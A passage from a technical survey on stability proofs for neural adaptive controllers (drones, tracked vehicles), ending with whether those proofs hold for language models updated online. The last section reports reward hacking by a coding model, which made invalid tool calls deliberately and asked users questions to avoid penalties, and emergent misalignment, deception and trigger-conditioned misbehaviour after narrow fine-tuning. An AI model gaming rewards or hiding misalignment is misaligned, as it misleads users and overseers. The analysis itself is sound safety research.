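Both the real and the predicted trajectories must stay in the compact set. This limits the length of a segment, because prediction errors can grow exponentially. In one test system, the growth rate was 1.45 per second. At that rate, the factor that multiplies the model's error in the proof is about 0.05 for a 0.05-second segment and 6.3 for a 1.6-second segment.

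The proof assumes that the real trajectory is bounded. In the experiments, a simple feedback controller kept the plant within limits while the network learned from it. The argument is not circular, because the network never controls the plant. The theorem therefore applies to learning a model, and a controller that used the model would need its own stability proof.

The experiments used four simulated machines: a pendulum, a pole on a cart, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the elbow (the acrobot) and a two-link arm (the reacher). Each method learned from 60 seconds of motion and then predicted unseen motion one second ahead. The table gives the median error over five runs as a fraction of the state's normal variation, first with clean measurements and then with noise on the velocities.

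| System | Weights | Before learning | Stored points, based on Hart and colleagues | Same segments as NODE-CL, standard Adam optimizer | NODE-CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 73 | 2.16 | 0.195 / 1.642 | 0.183 / 0.141 | 0.035 / 0.038 |
| Cart and pole | 146 | 2.08 | 0.251 / 1.984 | 0.311 / 0.741 | 0.381 / 0.302 |
| Acrobot | 162 | 1.52 | 1.409 / 2.015 | 1.002 / 2.129 | 1.545 / 1.279 |
| Reacher | 162 | 1.71 | 0.064 / 0.215 | 0.077 / 0.088 | 0.069 / 0.075 |

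Noise multiplied the stored-point method's error by a factor of 3 to 8 on three of the systems but barely affected NODE-CL there. The comparison somewhat favours NODE-CL, because the stored-point method's derivative estimator had been tuned on clean data. No method did well on the acrobot.

The gains in these runs were tuned for performance rather than derived from the proof's thresholds. NODE-CL ran with a leakage of 10⁻⁹, and the theorem would apply at that setting only if the coefficient of the quadratic remainder were below about 2 × 10⁻¹². The paper calls its conditions conservative and reports that the simulations stayed stable well outside them, so the evidence for stability at the tuned gains is experimental.

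A separate test used a small network as the plant, so that the ideal weights were known. NODE-CL reduced the error in the learned function to 0.3% of its normalized scale, but the distance to the ideal weights fell only to 80% of its starting value. In a run with the method's sliding-window version, the weight error in the directions that the motion excited fell to about a quarter of its starting value. The network therefore fit the function at the states it visited, but its weights moved little toward their ideal values in the other directions.

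In a simulation of a six-link swimmer with a 356-weight network, no method predicted better after 60 seconds than the untrained model. Computation also limits the size of the network, because NODE-CL keeps a matrix of adaptation gains with one row and one column for every weight. On the acrobot, each update took 16 of the 20 milliseconds available on one processor core. For the transformer used in flight, which has 40,080 weights, the matrix would have 1.6 billion entries.

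## Adapting only the last layer over frozen features

The output of a deep network is usually a weighted sum of the signals from its last hidden layer. A designer can train the hidden layers before deployment and then fix them, which makes those signals known functions of the measurements, called frozen features. The controller then adapts only the weights in the sum. The model is again linear in the adapted weights, so the Lyapunov proof needs no Taylor expansion.

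### The span of the features

Let the plant be x' = f(x) + u, where f depends on the operating condition, such as the wind. With frozen features φ(x), the last layer can produce any function of the form Wᵀφ(x), and these functions make up the span of the features. The distance from f to the span, over a compact set of states, is

δ̄ = min over W of max over x of |f(x) − Wᵀφ(x)|.

Let W* be the weights that attain this minimum, and δ(x) the mismatch they leave. The control law u = −2x + 2r − Ŵᵀφ(x) and the adaptive law with projection are the same as for Gaussian networks, so

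V' ≤ −2e² + eδ(x).

The earlier bound for projection therefore applies, with δ̄ in place of the largest disturbance. While the state stays in the compact set, e² eventually falls to about K²/γ + δ̄²/4 or less, where K is the limit on |W̃|. A higher adaptation gain γ shrinks the first term but not the second, because adaptation can only produce functions in the span of the frozen features. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine reach a similar result in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) by studying how neighbouring trajectories converge. They treat the learning error as an external disturbance and obtain a steady-state bound proportional to that error.

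### Training features across conditions

Good features should fit many conditions with few weights. Meta-learning, which trains a model on several related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one, is a way to find them. Given measurements y of the unknown force in conditions k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the designer minimizes

Σ_k Σ_i |y_ki − φ(x_ki)a_k|²

over the network φ, which all conditions share, and a separate weight vector a_k for each condition. In flight, the controller adapts only a.

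Several groups combined this idea with adaptive control in 2021. Richards, Azizan and colleagues trained features to improve tracking in a simulated control loop rather than to fit the force as closely as possible. Shi, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues analysed a controller that keeps improving the shared features as it moves from one environment to the next. A Caltech team tried meta-learned features on a drone but later judged them ineffective, with tracking similar to the baselines.

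### Neural-Fly

The Caltech team's next version, described in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022), worked much better. The team flew a 2.6-kilogram quadrotor along random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from still air to 6.1 metres per second, and collected 36,000 data points in 12 minutes of flight. The network takes the drone's velocity, attitude and motor commands and produces four features. The controller adapts 12 coefficients, one for each feature in each of the three force components.

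A drone tilts into the wind, so the network could learn features that use the tilt to identify the wind and fit a separate function for each wind. These features would fail if the drone reached the same tilt in a different wind. The team therefore trained a second network to predict the wind from the features, and penalized features that made the wind easy to predict.

The controller subtracts the estimated wind force φâ from an ordinary tracking controller's command. Its adaptive law is

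â' = −λâ − PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀs,

where s combines the velocity and position errors. The first term is leakage, the second reduces the error in predicting the measured force y, and the third is the usual tracking term. (The discrete version in the supplement prints the last term with a minus sign, which would make the cross terms in V' add instead of cancel.) The gain matrix P follows

P' = −2λP + Q − PφᵀR⁻¹φP,

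so it shrinks in directions where the features are informative. With M as the mass matrix, K the feedback gain and V = sᵀMs + ãᵀP⁻¹ã,

V' = −2sᵀKs − ãᵀ(φᵀR⁻¹φ + P⁻¹QP⁻¹)ã + disturbance terms.

The term with Q is negative for every nonzero coefficient error, even without excitation. The position error therefore converges exponentially to a ball of radius at most

C₁|d| + C₂|ε| + C₃(λ|a| + |a'|),

taking the largest value over time. Here d is the part of the force outside the span, ε is the measurement noise, and a' is the rate at which the ideal coefficients change. The result does not mean that the controller learns the wind without excitation. If the features were zero, the law would reduce to â' = −λâ, and the estimate would decay to zero in any wind. The proof also needs bounded features and a bounded d, so the compact-set question remains.

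The test flight followed a figure-eight 2.5 metres wide, at 6.28 seconds a lap, in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, twice the maximum in training. The table gives mean position errors over six laps, in centimetres.

| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear tracking with an integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
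| Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly's law with constant features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The fourth and last rows differ only in their features, so comparing them shows how much the learned features help. The learned features cut the error by 42% in still air and 35% at 4.2 metres per second, but by only 23% and 22% in the two steady winds above the training range. The smaller reductions would be expected if more of the force lies outside the features' span in stronger winds. But the reduction was 43% in the varying wind, which was also outside the training range. With a constant feature, the controller has to re-estimate the force whenever the drone or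 the wind changes, and O'Connell and colleagues argue that this lag limits such controllers. Features learned on a drone weighing little more than half as much worked nearly as well, so the features do not depend closely on one airframe.

O'Connell and colleagues argued in 2022 that on-board computers could not adapt a whole network as fast as a quadrotor's control loop runs, about 100 times a second. Akbari and colleagues have since adapted a whole transformer in flight, though at only about 20 commands a second. The case for adapting only the last layer now depends less on computing speed and more on the simpler proof and the small amount of data needed to fit 12 numbers.

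### Features from vision models

The features can also describe the surroundings. *MAGIC-VFM* (Lupu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) passes camera images through a visual foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images. A smaller network combines the foundation model's output with the vehicle's velocity. On a tracked vehicle, the controller adapts four last-layer weights.

If the tracks move at speed u, the vehicle moves at u/(1 + κ), where κ measures the slip. Slip changes the strength of the input, so the controller adapts these weights in the matrix that multiplies the input. The controller has to invert its estimate of this matrix, so the estimate must stay away from singular matrices, just as b̂ had to stay away from zero.

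The images let the controller adjust to a change of ground without waiting for a tracking error. Deep and shallow sand can look alike but behave differently, so during training Lupu and colleagues fit the last-layer weights separately to short stretches of driving, while all stretches share one set of features. They prove exponential convergence to an error ball. In outdoor tests on slopes and with degraded tracks, the vehicle tracked significantly better than with an adaptive controller that lacked the visual features.

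Later work applies the same division to whole control policies. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) freezes a pretrained controller for a humanoid robot and trains only a second policy that corrects its output. This second policy is a multilayer network, so the linear proof does not apply. *RoboAda* (2026) addresses frozen robot policies that operate under physical conditions they cannot observe.

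### A condition outside the span

Suppose the designer trained the network on plants x' = ax + u with many values of a, and it learned the single feature φ = x. In the running example, a = 1, so the ideal weight is 1. In deployment, a new force changes the dynamics to f(x) = x + 0.2x². Every multiple of x now differs from f by at least 0.2 somewhere between x = −1 and x = 1.

Suppose the command makes the model follow xm = sin t, with γ = 1. To a good approximation, the weight settles into a small oscillation around 1.05 and stays between 0.9 and 1.2. The tracking error also oscillates, with a root-mean-square value of about 0.06 and a peak of about 0.09. This error persists however long the controller adapts, but it would tend to zero if x² were added as a second feature.

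A much higher adaptation gain would reduce the error by moving the weight closer to 1 + 0.2x as x changes. The weight would then vary with the state through each cycle instead of describing the condition, and the loop would again be vulnerable to actuator lags and noise.

Several natural warning signs are absent here. The weight is close to a value from training, and the feature takes the same values as before, so a test for unfamiliar features detects nothing unusual. At a constant command of 1, even the tracking error disappears, because a weight of 1.2 gives exactly the right force at x = 1.

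A more reliable check is to record the force y = x' − u over a window of varied motion, fit the best constant weight to it, and examine the remainder. If only the weight is wrong, the fit removes the error. In the example, the best weight over a cycle is about 1 and the remainder is about 0.2x², with a root-mean-square of 0.12. If the noise in y is known to be 0.02, this remainder is clear evidence of a problem. Plotting it against x helps distinguish a missing feature from an outside disturbance, which need not depend on x. The trajectory mismatch in *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* could serve the same purpose without an estimate of x'. Any such monitor needs varied motion and can only show that the features are inadequate.

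### Retraining the hidden layers

The controller can repair the features by retraining the hidden layers, a scheme Joshi and Chowdhary proposed in *Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control* (2019). The last layer keeps adapting under the classical law with projection, while a slower process trains the hidden layers on batches of recorded data from a buffer and then swaps in the new features. In simulations using hidden layers of 200 and 100 units, a quadrotor tracked its path more closely than with two earlier adaptive controllers. With the trained network, the quadrotor also kept tracking a similar path after adaptation stopped.

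The true force is unknown, so Joshi and Chowdhary train on the last layer's estimates of it. Training on these estimates can work even when the current features are inadequate. In the example above, holding the plant at x = 1 gives a weight of 1.2 and an estimated force of 1.2, while holding it at x = −1 gives 0.8 and −0.8. No single weight fits both points, so retraining on them can learn the missing x² term. But the estimates are accurate only where tracking is good. Joshi and Chowdhary justify them by assuming the tracking error tends to zero, but their theorem proves only that it stays bounded.

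Swapping features can be dangerous even if the new network is just as good. Suppose f(x) = x, the feature is x, and the weight has its ideal value of 1. Retraining might return the feature −x, for which the ideal weight is −1. If the controller swaps the feature but keeps the old weight, the loop changes from x' = −2x + 2r to x' = 2r. Under a constant command of 1, x climbs steadily until the weight adapts. With γ = 1, the swap raises V from 0 to 2 because the ideal weight jumps from 1 to −1.

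A proof that allows for such jumps usually requires a dwell time, a minimum interval τ between swaps. Suppose V' ≤ −αV + β between swaps, and no swap raises V by more than J. Then V eventually stays below about

β/α + J/(1 − exp(−ατ)).

Frequent swaps make the second term large. To keep it at or below 10% of J, τ must be at least 2.4/α. At the leakage example's rate of α = 0.01 per second, this minimum is four minutes. At the stored-data example's rate of 2 per second, it is 1.2 seconds, provided the controller recomputes the stored features with the new network. Refitting the last layer to recorded data at each swap also helps by reducing J.

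Joshi and Chowdhary set no dwell time. They treat the largest output change that any swap could cause as a disturbance and add it to the approximation error. With 100 features between −1 and 1, that change can be as large as 20 times the norm of the weight vector, so the bound is very loose. Their proof also keeps the same ideal weights across a swap, which leaves out the jump in V. *Asynchronous Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control* (2020) continued this line of work.

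Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, address the switching problem for neural controllers. They point out that switching between two controllers can destabilize a plant even if each controller stabilizes it on its own. They give conditions that limit how strongly each controller can amplify its input and allow updates either on a schedule or when the state meets a test. Under these conditions, the loop remains stable after any number of updates, even if the training of a new controller stops early.

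Ogri, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems*, use two-speed training to estimate states that the sensors do not measure. The last layer learns from stored data in real time, and the hidden layers receive occasional batch updates. Their control law confines the state to a compact set regardless of the estimation error, so the designer can calculate the error bound on that set without circular reasoning.

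### Choosing which layer to adapt

The last layer is not always the best one to adapt. For example, in a network with output w₂ tanh(w₁x), adapting w₂ is enough if a fault requires 3 tanh(x), but adapting w₁ is not, because no value of w₁ can raise the output above w₂. If the fault instead requires tanh(2x), only adapting w₁ can produce it.

Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, choose which layer to adapt by experiment. They train a network to correct for simulated actuator faults, then add small random changes to one layer at a time and measure the effect on tracking error under faults not included in the training. In operation, they adapt the layer whose changes reduce the error most on average. For a simulated spacecraft with four reaction wheels, they selected the fourth of six layers. When two wheels lost 50% and 75% of their effectiveness for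 part of the run, adapting the fourth layer gave a smaller error than adapting the first, the fifth or none. The comparison leaves out the sixth and last layer, which is the usual choice, so it does not show that adapting the fourth layer works better than adapting the last.

The proof assumes that the network can correct the fault up to a small error with some constant, bounded weights in the selected layer. Taheri and colleagues call this a standard assumption. For a last layer over rich features, it means that a linear combination of the features can approximate the correction, which the designer can test by fitting weights to data. For a hidden layer, the correction must also pass through the frozen layers above, which may be unable to produce it.

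In the simulation, a faulty actuator with a quarter of its normal effectiveness needs four times the normal command, so the network must add three times the normal command. During training, Taheri and colleagues limit every layer so that the network's output can change no faster than its input. A single such actuator would therefore need a correction about three times steeper than the trained network can produce, and the adapted layer would have to grow enough to supply it. Sharing the work among four wheels reduces this requirement but does not remove it. The layer's ideal setting also changes whenever a fault begins or ends.

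Adapting a hidden layer brings back the linearization error that frozen features had removed. Taheri and colleagues assume that this error stays below a constant. But the error depends on the weight error, which the theorem is supposed to bound. Projection could bound the weight error in advance, but their adaptive law uses leakage without it.

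## Which assumptions fail for large models that learn online

Neural-Fly adapted 12 parameters in flight, and the adaptive transformer adapted about 40,000. Large language models have billions of weights, and some developers now update those weights while people are using the models. The classical stability proof applies to these models only if its assumptions hold for them, and most of those assumptions were made with physical systems in mind.

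### How deployed models change

Most language models run with fixed weights after release. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) observes that developers usually discard the experience a model gathers in use. The models improve when a developer fine-tunes them (trains them further on new data) and releases the result.

Fine-tuning often changes only an adapter, a small set of added weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind, the layer uses W + BA, where W is the original weight matrix and stays frozen, and training adjusts only the two thin matrices B and A. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, this reduces the number of trained weights from 16.8 million to 131,072.

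Other systems learn during use. Test-time training briefly trains the model on material related to the current task before it answers. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares updating the weights with keeping past experience in the text the model reads, and argues for developing the two together. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that stores an agent's attempts and repeatedly trains on them in the background. On the one task tested, weight updates transferred better to later scenarios and caused less forgetting than keeping the experience in the text.

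The large model that most closely resembles a classical adaptive controller is Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor updates all the model's weights from users' behaviour. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs a set of tests. If the tests show no significant regression, it releases the new version, as often as every five hours. The tests serve the same function as the supervisor that Landau and colleagues place above an adaptive loop. In the company's own comparison, edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

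### The premises

In a large model that learns online, the weights correspond to the parameter estimate θ̂, the learning rate to the adaptation gain, and users' feedback to the error e. The classical theorem, as Annaswamy and colleagues state it, assumes a constant ideal parameter θ*, a known reference model, a measured regressor and an input gain of known sign. The later versions for disturbances and networks also assume a compact set, a bound on θ* and, for parameter convergence, excitation.

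| Premise | Verdict for a large model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A constant ideal parameter exists | Fails, partly repairable | Tasks and users change; a best set of weights exists only by definition |
| The error arrives at once | Repairable | Slower updates tolerate more delay |
| The error is the quantity that matters | Fails | Feedback is a proxy that training can exploit |
| The effect of an update has a known sign | Untestable beyond measured behaviour | The gradient fixes the sign only for the training loss |
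| The model is linear in its parameters, or the remainder is bounded | Fails for the whole network, repairable for the last layer | The layers multiply one another's weights |
| Inputs stay in a compact set | Holds, but the error bound on the set is untestable | The set is finite but astronomically large |
| A bound on θ* is known | Untestable | A developer can choose a bound but cannot check that good weights satisfy it |
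| The data excite every direction | Fails | There are too many directions and too few independent observations |

### The ideal weights and the measured error

In the running example, k* = 3 is a property of the plant. A language model has no such reference value, because what counts as a good answer depends on who asks and why. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single user reply may imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

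*LyLA-Therm* partly solves this problem by defining θ* as the best member of a chosen set of weights. Such a member exists, but its remaining loss is unknown and acts as a disturbance. If the tasks change, θ* also moves, which adds the destabilizing term that appeared in V' when k* varied.

Delay is easier to handle. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and Jackson and colleagues expect agents that work alone for longer to wait several hours. Suppose the adaptive law in the running example receives x and e late by a time τ. Near the ideal gain with r = 1, the growth rates s of the error satisfy

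s² + 2s + γe^(−sτ) = 0,

where e is here the base of natural logarithms. With γ = 1, the loop becomes unstable once τ exceeds about 2.7 units of time. With γ = 0.1, it tolerates a delay of about 31 units but adapts more slowly.

Changing the learning rate cannot fix an error signal that measures the wrong thing. Cursor's training system originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. A broken call on a difficult task therefore never received a negative reward, and Composer learned to make such calls deliberately. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

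A second fault, which was harder to see, was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the model could avoid any penalty for bad code by asking the user a question instead. Some questions are useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many, and the rate of editing fell steeply until monitoring caught it. Parameter drift has the same structure, because the measured error also keeps improving until the system becomes unstable.

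Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in simulated tests, because people notice when their work does not get done. The argument is convincing for failures that users notice, but a wrong answer that pleases the user would raise the reward, and more feedback of the same kind would not correct it.

### The sign of an update's effect

A small gradient step with learning rate η changes the training loss by about −η|g|², where g is the gradient, so the loss should fall. The same step changes another measure h of the model's behaviour by about −η∇hᵀg, which can be positive or negative depending on the angle between the two gradients. A developer can estimate this second change only for behaviours that someone has thought to test.

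Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) showed in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that the untested effects can extend far beyond the training task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws, with no comment on the flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice or claims that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. When they fine-tuned the later GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. They call this effect emergent misalignment.

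Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The same outputs therefore affected the model's general behaviour differently depending on the request that preceded them.

The researchers also tracked an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, during training. Models trained on secure and insecure code first diverged in their coding behaviour, which kept changing, and began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps. Betley and colleagues conclude that stopping early is not a simple remedy. Gaudio and colleagues treat early stopping as the machine-learning counterpart of the dead zone, which likewise depends only on the error that drives the adaptation.

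A larger comparison found that models differ enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets, using LoRA adapters of rank 32. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 test items and left out items from the same domain as the training data. For each kind, if the rate rises from q to q', the shift is

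(q' − q)/(1 − q),

so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The table shows averages over the datasets.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
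| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Twelve of the datasets had a matched control with the same prompts but good answers, and models trained on the controls barely shifted. This is strong evidence that the bad answers caused the change. The exact sizes of the shifts are less certain because each combination had only one training run. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its shift may reflect lower competence. Model size did not clearly predict susceptibility.

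Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models on the eight questions from the original experiments, but it shifted discrimination by an average of 0.18. An evaluation gate that used only those eight questions would have passed an update that made the model more discriminatory.

Experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced misalignment after narrow training, but the effect was highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but the researchers traced most of this apparent recovery to differences in answer length. These results are a good reason to distrust any single misalignment rate. They don't support a stability proof, because a designer cannot state in advance the sign of an effect that depends on such details.

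### Ordinary data and lost refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data typically raises the share of harmful requests that receive an unsafe answer. It cites earlier experiments in which this share sometimes reached its ceiling after as few as 100 examples.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Safety fell substantially in both models, though less than after training on harmful data. A method that protects the internal structure behind refusals preserved safety much better and still performed competitively on the mathematics.

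*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning speech-processing models on harmless recordings raised the rate of successful attacks from single digits to as high as 87%. The researchers selected the recordings with a proximity filter, so the highest figure reflects an unfavourable choice of data, not a typical one. After training, the models could still detect harmful requests but no longer refused them.

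One would expect these results from a lack of excitation. Mathematics problems contain no dangerous requests, so the training loss barely depends on whether the model would refuse one. Similarly, Zhao's plant with leakage drifted into instability under a constant command while the tracking error stayed small.

### The arithmetic of scale

Patil notes that each scalar observation informs at most one direction of parameter space, so a full-rank data matrix for p weights needs at least p independent observations. A model with 10¹⁰ weights needs at least ten billion, and persistent excitation requires that many again in every window. If each token counts as one observation, a cycle that collects a few billion tokens falls short even if all of them are independent. Concurrent learning would need to store the same number of independent observations, and the data matrix would have 10²⁰ entries,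 which would take up 200 exabytes at two bytes each.

An adapter has fewer weights but introduces additional directions that no data can excite. For any invertible r-by-r matrix M, replacing B by BM and A by M⁻¹A leaves the product BA unchanged. An adapter of full rank r therefore has r² directions in which the model's output stays exactly the same, or 256 for rank 16. These are harmless because they do not affect behaviour. The danger comes from directions that affect behaviour only on inputs that the training data do not contain.

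The tracking proof does not need excitation, but the proofs with leakage need a bound θ̄ on the size of the ideal weights, and their residual contains σθ̄²/2. If 10¹⁰ weights have a typical size of 0.02, then

θ̄² = 10¹⁰ × 0.02² = 4 million,

and θ̄ = 2,000. With σ = 10⁻⁶, as in the transformer flight, the residual is 2. A smaller σ reduces it but also slows the guaranteed convergence in proportion, so the final bound stays the same. For a loop of the same form as the running example, with σγ below 4, leakage alone gives

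|e| ≤ θ̄/√γ,

or 2,000 for γ = 1. By comparison, a model that guessed uniformly among 151,680 tokens would have an average prediction loss of 11.9 in the usual logarithmic units. If e were that loss, the bound would permit a model far worse than random guessing. A pull towards the pretrained weights would replace θ̄ with the distance between those weights and the ideal ones, but that distance is also unknown.

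The compact-set assumption holds for a model with a fixed vocabulary and a limit on input length, because the model has only finitely many possible inputs and a finite set is always compact. A largest approximation error over this set therefore exists. But with a vocabulary of 151,680 tokens and an input of 2,048 tokens, there are about 10^10,610 possible inputs, too many to find that error by testing. Betley and colleagues produced models that were misaligned only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message, so a test that omitted the trigger would miss the misalignment.

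### Forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn

A classical adaptive law can lose a good gain while excitation is absent and then relearn it just as quickly, but neither the loss nor the quick relearning is guaranteed for a network.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3-4B one at a time. For each fact, they trained a new rank-16 adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next fact. After 20 facts, a model trained on plain repetitions of each statement correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19. A model trained on 24 varied examples per fact correctly answered 46%.

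In another experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, and independently varied how they taught the first fact and the later ones. Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the first by 37.6 percentage points, while how they taught the first made no clear difference. A developer who checks an update right after making it therefore learns little about whether it will last, because that depends mostly on later training.

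The weights still carried a trace of a fact after the model could no longer answer questions about it. In 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, the original statement kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training.

Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn something new. In experiments on image classification and reinforcement learning, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024) showed that a deep network trained with standard methods can get worse at learning over a long series of tasks, until it learns no better than a shallow one.

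Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models. They trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million weights outside the token embeddings, on a repeating cycle of eight languages. Each language supplied 5 billion tokens per cycle. After each cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its error fell. The two smallest models learned Vietnamese less well from the second cycle on, while the 83-million-weight model began to get worse only after the seventh. The largest model first improved by more than 1.5%, but all of the models eventually got worse.

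Plasticity loss began later in larger models, but the delay grew less than proportionally with size. The loss also occurred when the mixture of languages stayed constant. The models were far smaller than those that companies deploy, so the claim that large models will eventually lose plasticity is an extrapolation. This matters for adaptive control because the effective adaptation gain depends on the state of the network. When the network's Jacobian Φ' replaces the regressor, a gradient step changes the output in proportion to Φ'ΓΦ'ᵀ. This product can change even when Γ is constant, and units that have stopped responding contribute nothing to it.

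### Small changes and few parameters

One defense of the classical approach is that updates are small, and any smooth network is nearly linear over a short enough distance in weight space. The error in the linear approximation shrinks with the square of the distance, while the linear term shrinks only in proportion to it. O'Neill and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that forgetting grows in proportion to how far an update moves the model.

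But a linear effect is not necessarily a narrow one. If training on an input x reduces a squared error e, the output for another input x' changes by about

−ηΦ'(x')Φ'(x)ᵀe.

In a nearly linear model, training on one input leaves the output on another unchanged only if the two inputs' Jacobians are orthogonal, so the model can change on inputs far from the training data. Linearity also makes such changes more predictable, and there is some evidence that they can be predicted. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's internal activations on the evaluation questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could be used to predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards. This could help a developer decide what to test before releasing an update, but only among questions already in its evaluation set.

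Small updates also accumulate. One update every five hours makes 1,752 a year. If they all point the same way, the total distance is 1,752 times that of one update, and the bound on the remainder is about three million times larger. If their directions are random, the distance is about 42 times that of one update, and the bound is 1,752 times larger.

Adapting only a few parameters simplifies the calculations, but it does not reliably limit changes in behaviour. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which rank-1 adapters were enough to cause emergent misalignment. The best evidence to the contrary is their own result for Qwen3.8-27B, whose misalignment rate moved only from 0.135 to 0.137 even though its adapters trained normally. They suggest that LoRA had less influence on this model because it changed the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers. The other 48 use a different mechanism,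 which LoRA left unchanged. If they are right, which weights are adapted matters more than how many, but no experiment has yet tested this explanation separately from other differences between the models.

O'Neill and colleagues also found no clear benefit from keeping successive updates in separate directions. A penalty reduced the overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to be conclusive. The overlap was already tiny without the penalty, so interference between the adapters' directions was probably not the main cause of forgetting.

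*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the most direct comparison between limits on weights and limits on behaviour. The researchers identified a small set of directions in a model's activations that four unrelated kinds of bad training data shared. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while applying the same projection to the weight gradient left it at 26.6%. A projection in parameter space still guarantees its limit on the weights, but in this experiment that limit barely reduced misalignment.

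Adapting only the output layer over frozen features restores linearity, but in a language model with 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 151,680 tokens, that layer has 621 million weights. Adapting it also cannot supply information that the features lack, as in the example with the missing x² term.

### Regret and stability

Online learning theory bounds regret, the learner's total excess loss over the best fixed parameter, without assuming a constant ideal parameter or a plant model. Gibson and Acharya present the standard proof of a regret bound alongside a proof from adaptive control.

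Suppose the parameters stay in a convex set of diameter D, no gradient is longer than G, and every loss is convex. If the learning rate at step t is D/(G√t) and a projection keeps the estimate in the set, then after T steps

regret ≤ 1.5GD√T.

The average regret therefore tends to zero, even if an adversary chooses the losses. The proof follows the distance between the estimate and the best fixed parameter θ̄. (Here θ̄ is a parameter, not the bound used above.) Convexity enters through the inequality

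∇ℓ(θ̂)ᵀ(θ̂ − θ̄) ≥ ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ̄),

which ensures that a step against the gradient makes progress towards θ̄ whenever θ̄ has the lower loss.

Without convexity, a gradient step can move away from θ̄. In the sine example, where the loss is (sin θ − sin 1)²/2, this happens at θ̂ = 5 with θ̄ = 1. The left side of the inequality is then −2.04 and the right side is 1.62. The loss of a deep network as a function of all its weights is not convex either, so this proof does not cover it.

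The other crucial assumption is that gradients are bounded. In ordinary online prediction, the inputs do not depend on the learner's earlier estimates, so it is reasonable to assume they are bounded. In adaptive control, the regressor includes the plant's state, so there is no fixed gradient bound G until the loop has been proved stable, and that proof must itself show that the regressor is bounded. If the running example starts from rest with r = 1 and a gain held at 0, x reaches about 295 after five units of time, and the product xe that drives the adaptive law is about 87,000.

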